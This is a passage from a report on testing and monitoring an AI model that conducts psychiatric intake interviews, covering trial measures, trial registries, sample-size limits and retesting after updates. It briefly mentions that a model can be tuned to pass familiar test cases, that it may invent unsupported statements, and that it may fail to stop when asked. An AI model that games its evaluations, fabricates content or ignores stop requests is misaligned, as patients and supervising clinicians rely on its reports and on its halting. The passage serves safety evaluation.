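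A physician supervised every conversation, so the trial could not have saved physicians any time. That supervision is reasonable in a safety study, but a clinic should not assume the same results would hold without it.

### What a psychiatric trial should measure

A trial of psychiatric intake could keep the live supervisor and the debriefing but add an independent interview. A clinician would assess each patient before reading the transcript. Patients might tell their story better the second time, so the trial should randomize whether the model or the clinician goes first. It should record at least the following:

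| Requirement | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Missed facts, the ranking of diagnoses, and both under-triage and over-triage |
| Not misleading | Invented or unsupported statements in each report, and who patients believed would read their answers |
| Correctability | Every correction, whether it was valid, and whether the final report changed |
| Halting | Every request to stop, the time until the system fell silent, any later message, and the time until a person followed up |

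The analysis has to include people who left early. If few patients ask to stop, staff can test the stop button at random points in practice interviews.

None of this testing would show that the intake helps. To find out, the clinic would need to randomly assign some patients to the model's intake and others to the usual wait, then compare how soon urgent cases saw a clinician, how many patients dropped out, and how much clinician time each assessment took. An accurate model could still bring no benefit, for example if reading its reports took as much time as they saved.

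A trial of 100 patients would still be too small to measure rare harms reliably. If 5% of patients are at acute risk, as assumed earlier, the trial would include about five of them. Even if the model handled all five correctly, its failure rate for such patients could still be as high as 45%, the same limit that five runs without a failure gave in 2024. Simulations are therefore needed to supply the rare cases, and the trial is needed to check whether patients behave as the simulations assume.

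### Trials on the registers

In the trial closest to this design, listed in BiotechHunter's *Evaluating Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Depression Management*, researchers plan to enrol 130 people with major depression. A language model will collect their medical histories while clinicians monitor the conversations in real time. Each participant will go through both the AI intake and usual care, in random order, according to Syfrah, another trial directory, and the researchers will follow them for four months. The trial was due to start in April 2026, but both directories listed it as not yet recruiting. Its main results are not due until after April 2028.

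PatientMatch's *Expansion and Evaluation of AI-generated Clinical Assessment (AI-COA®) of Depression and Anxiety*, a Texas trial, concerns the narrower task of measuring how severe someone's depression or anxiety is. PlainTrial lists a target of 120 participants and a start date of September 2025. The main outcome is agreement on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression. Good agreement would support using the score, but it would not show that the interviewer could distinguish depression from bipolar disorder.

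Veeva lists a study of a GPT-4o voice chatbot that screens 100 people for depression. The study excludes anyone with a current diagnosis such as psychosis or bipolar disorder, and anyone whom a psychiatrist is treating for depression. This protects participants but leaves out many of the people a psychiatric clinic sees. Ruth could have joined because depression was her only diagnosis at the time.

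Two studies of automated interviews involve children and teenagers. ISRCTN's *Assessing the effectiveness of a screening interview for identifying observable cues* (2025) lists one as completed, and FindATrial's *Digitizing and automating diagnostic interviews for children and teens* describes another with 35 participants and no comparison group. Neither study can establish whether a language model should interview adults on a waiting list.

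### Monitoring, and testing again after an update

Test results apply only to the version tested. The Johns Hopkins researchers recommend repeating the evaluation after any major change to the model, its instructions or the clinic's workflow, and whenever clinical standards change. Garcia and colleagues' certification scheme has a similar rule. The clinic can retest after a change only if it knows about it, so its contract should prevent the developer from replacing the model without notice and let the clinic return to the previous version.

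A full retest with 300 simulated interviews would take a psychiatrist 50 hours at ten minutes per interview. An automatic grader could read them first and flag the suspicious ones, but the clinic would have to check a random sample of the rest for missed failures. If the grader missed half the failures, 300 interviews with no detected failures would support an upper limit of about 2% on the failure rate, rather than 1%.

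The test set should include cases that earlier versions failed, to check that old errors have not returned. It also needs new cases, because a developer can adjust a model until it passes familiar ones. The stop button needs retesting even when only the software around the model has changed.

Between updates, the clinic can track how many patients the model flags, how often it abstains, how often clinicians correct its reports, how many people leave early and how long they wait for a response to an alert. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate, though it may reflect a change in the patients rather than a fault. Breaking the figures down by age, gender, language and referral route can reveal a problem that affects only one group.

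Staff cannot use alerts to find the patients the model failed to flag. In the earlier screening example, five of the 860 unflagged patients were at acute risk, so staff would have to call about 170 unflagged patients to find one. Checking for missed cases takes less extra work in supervised intake, because a clinician eventually assesses everyone who stays on the list. The clinic can compare each assessment with the model's original rating, as long as the clinician records a judgement before seeing that rating. If the appointment is nine weeks later, the comparison will come too late for some patients, and the patient's condition may have changed since the rating.

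The clinic should decide in advance what would make it suspend the model. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that even an isolated failure, especially a missed crisis, warrants investigation. Detecting a statistically significant rise in missed crises could take thousands of interviews, so after one confirmed case the clinic should pause new interviews until it knows the cause.
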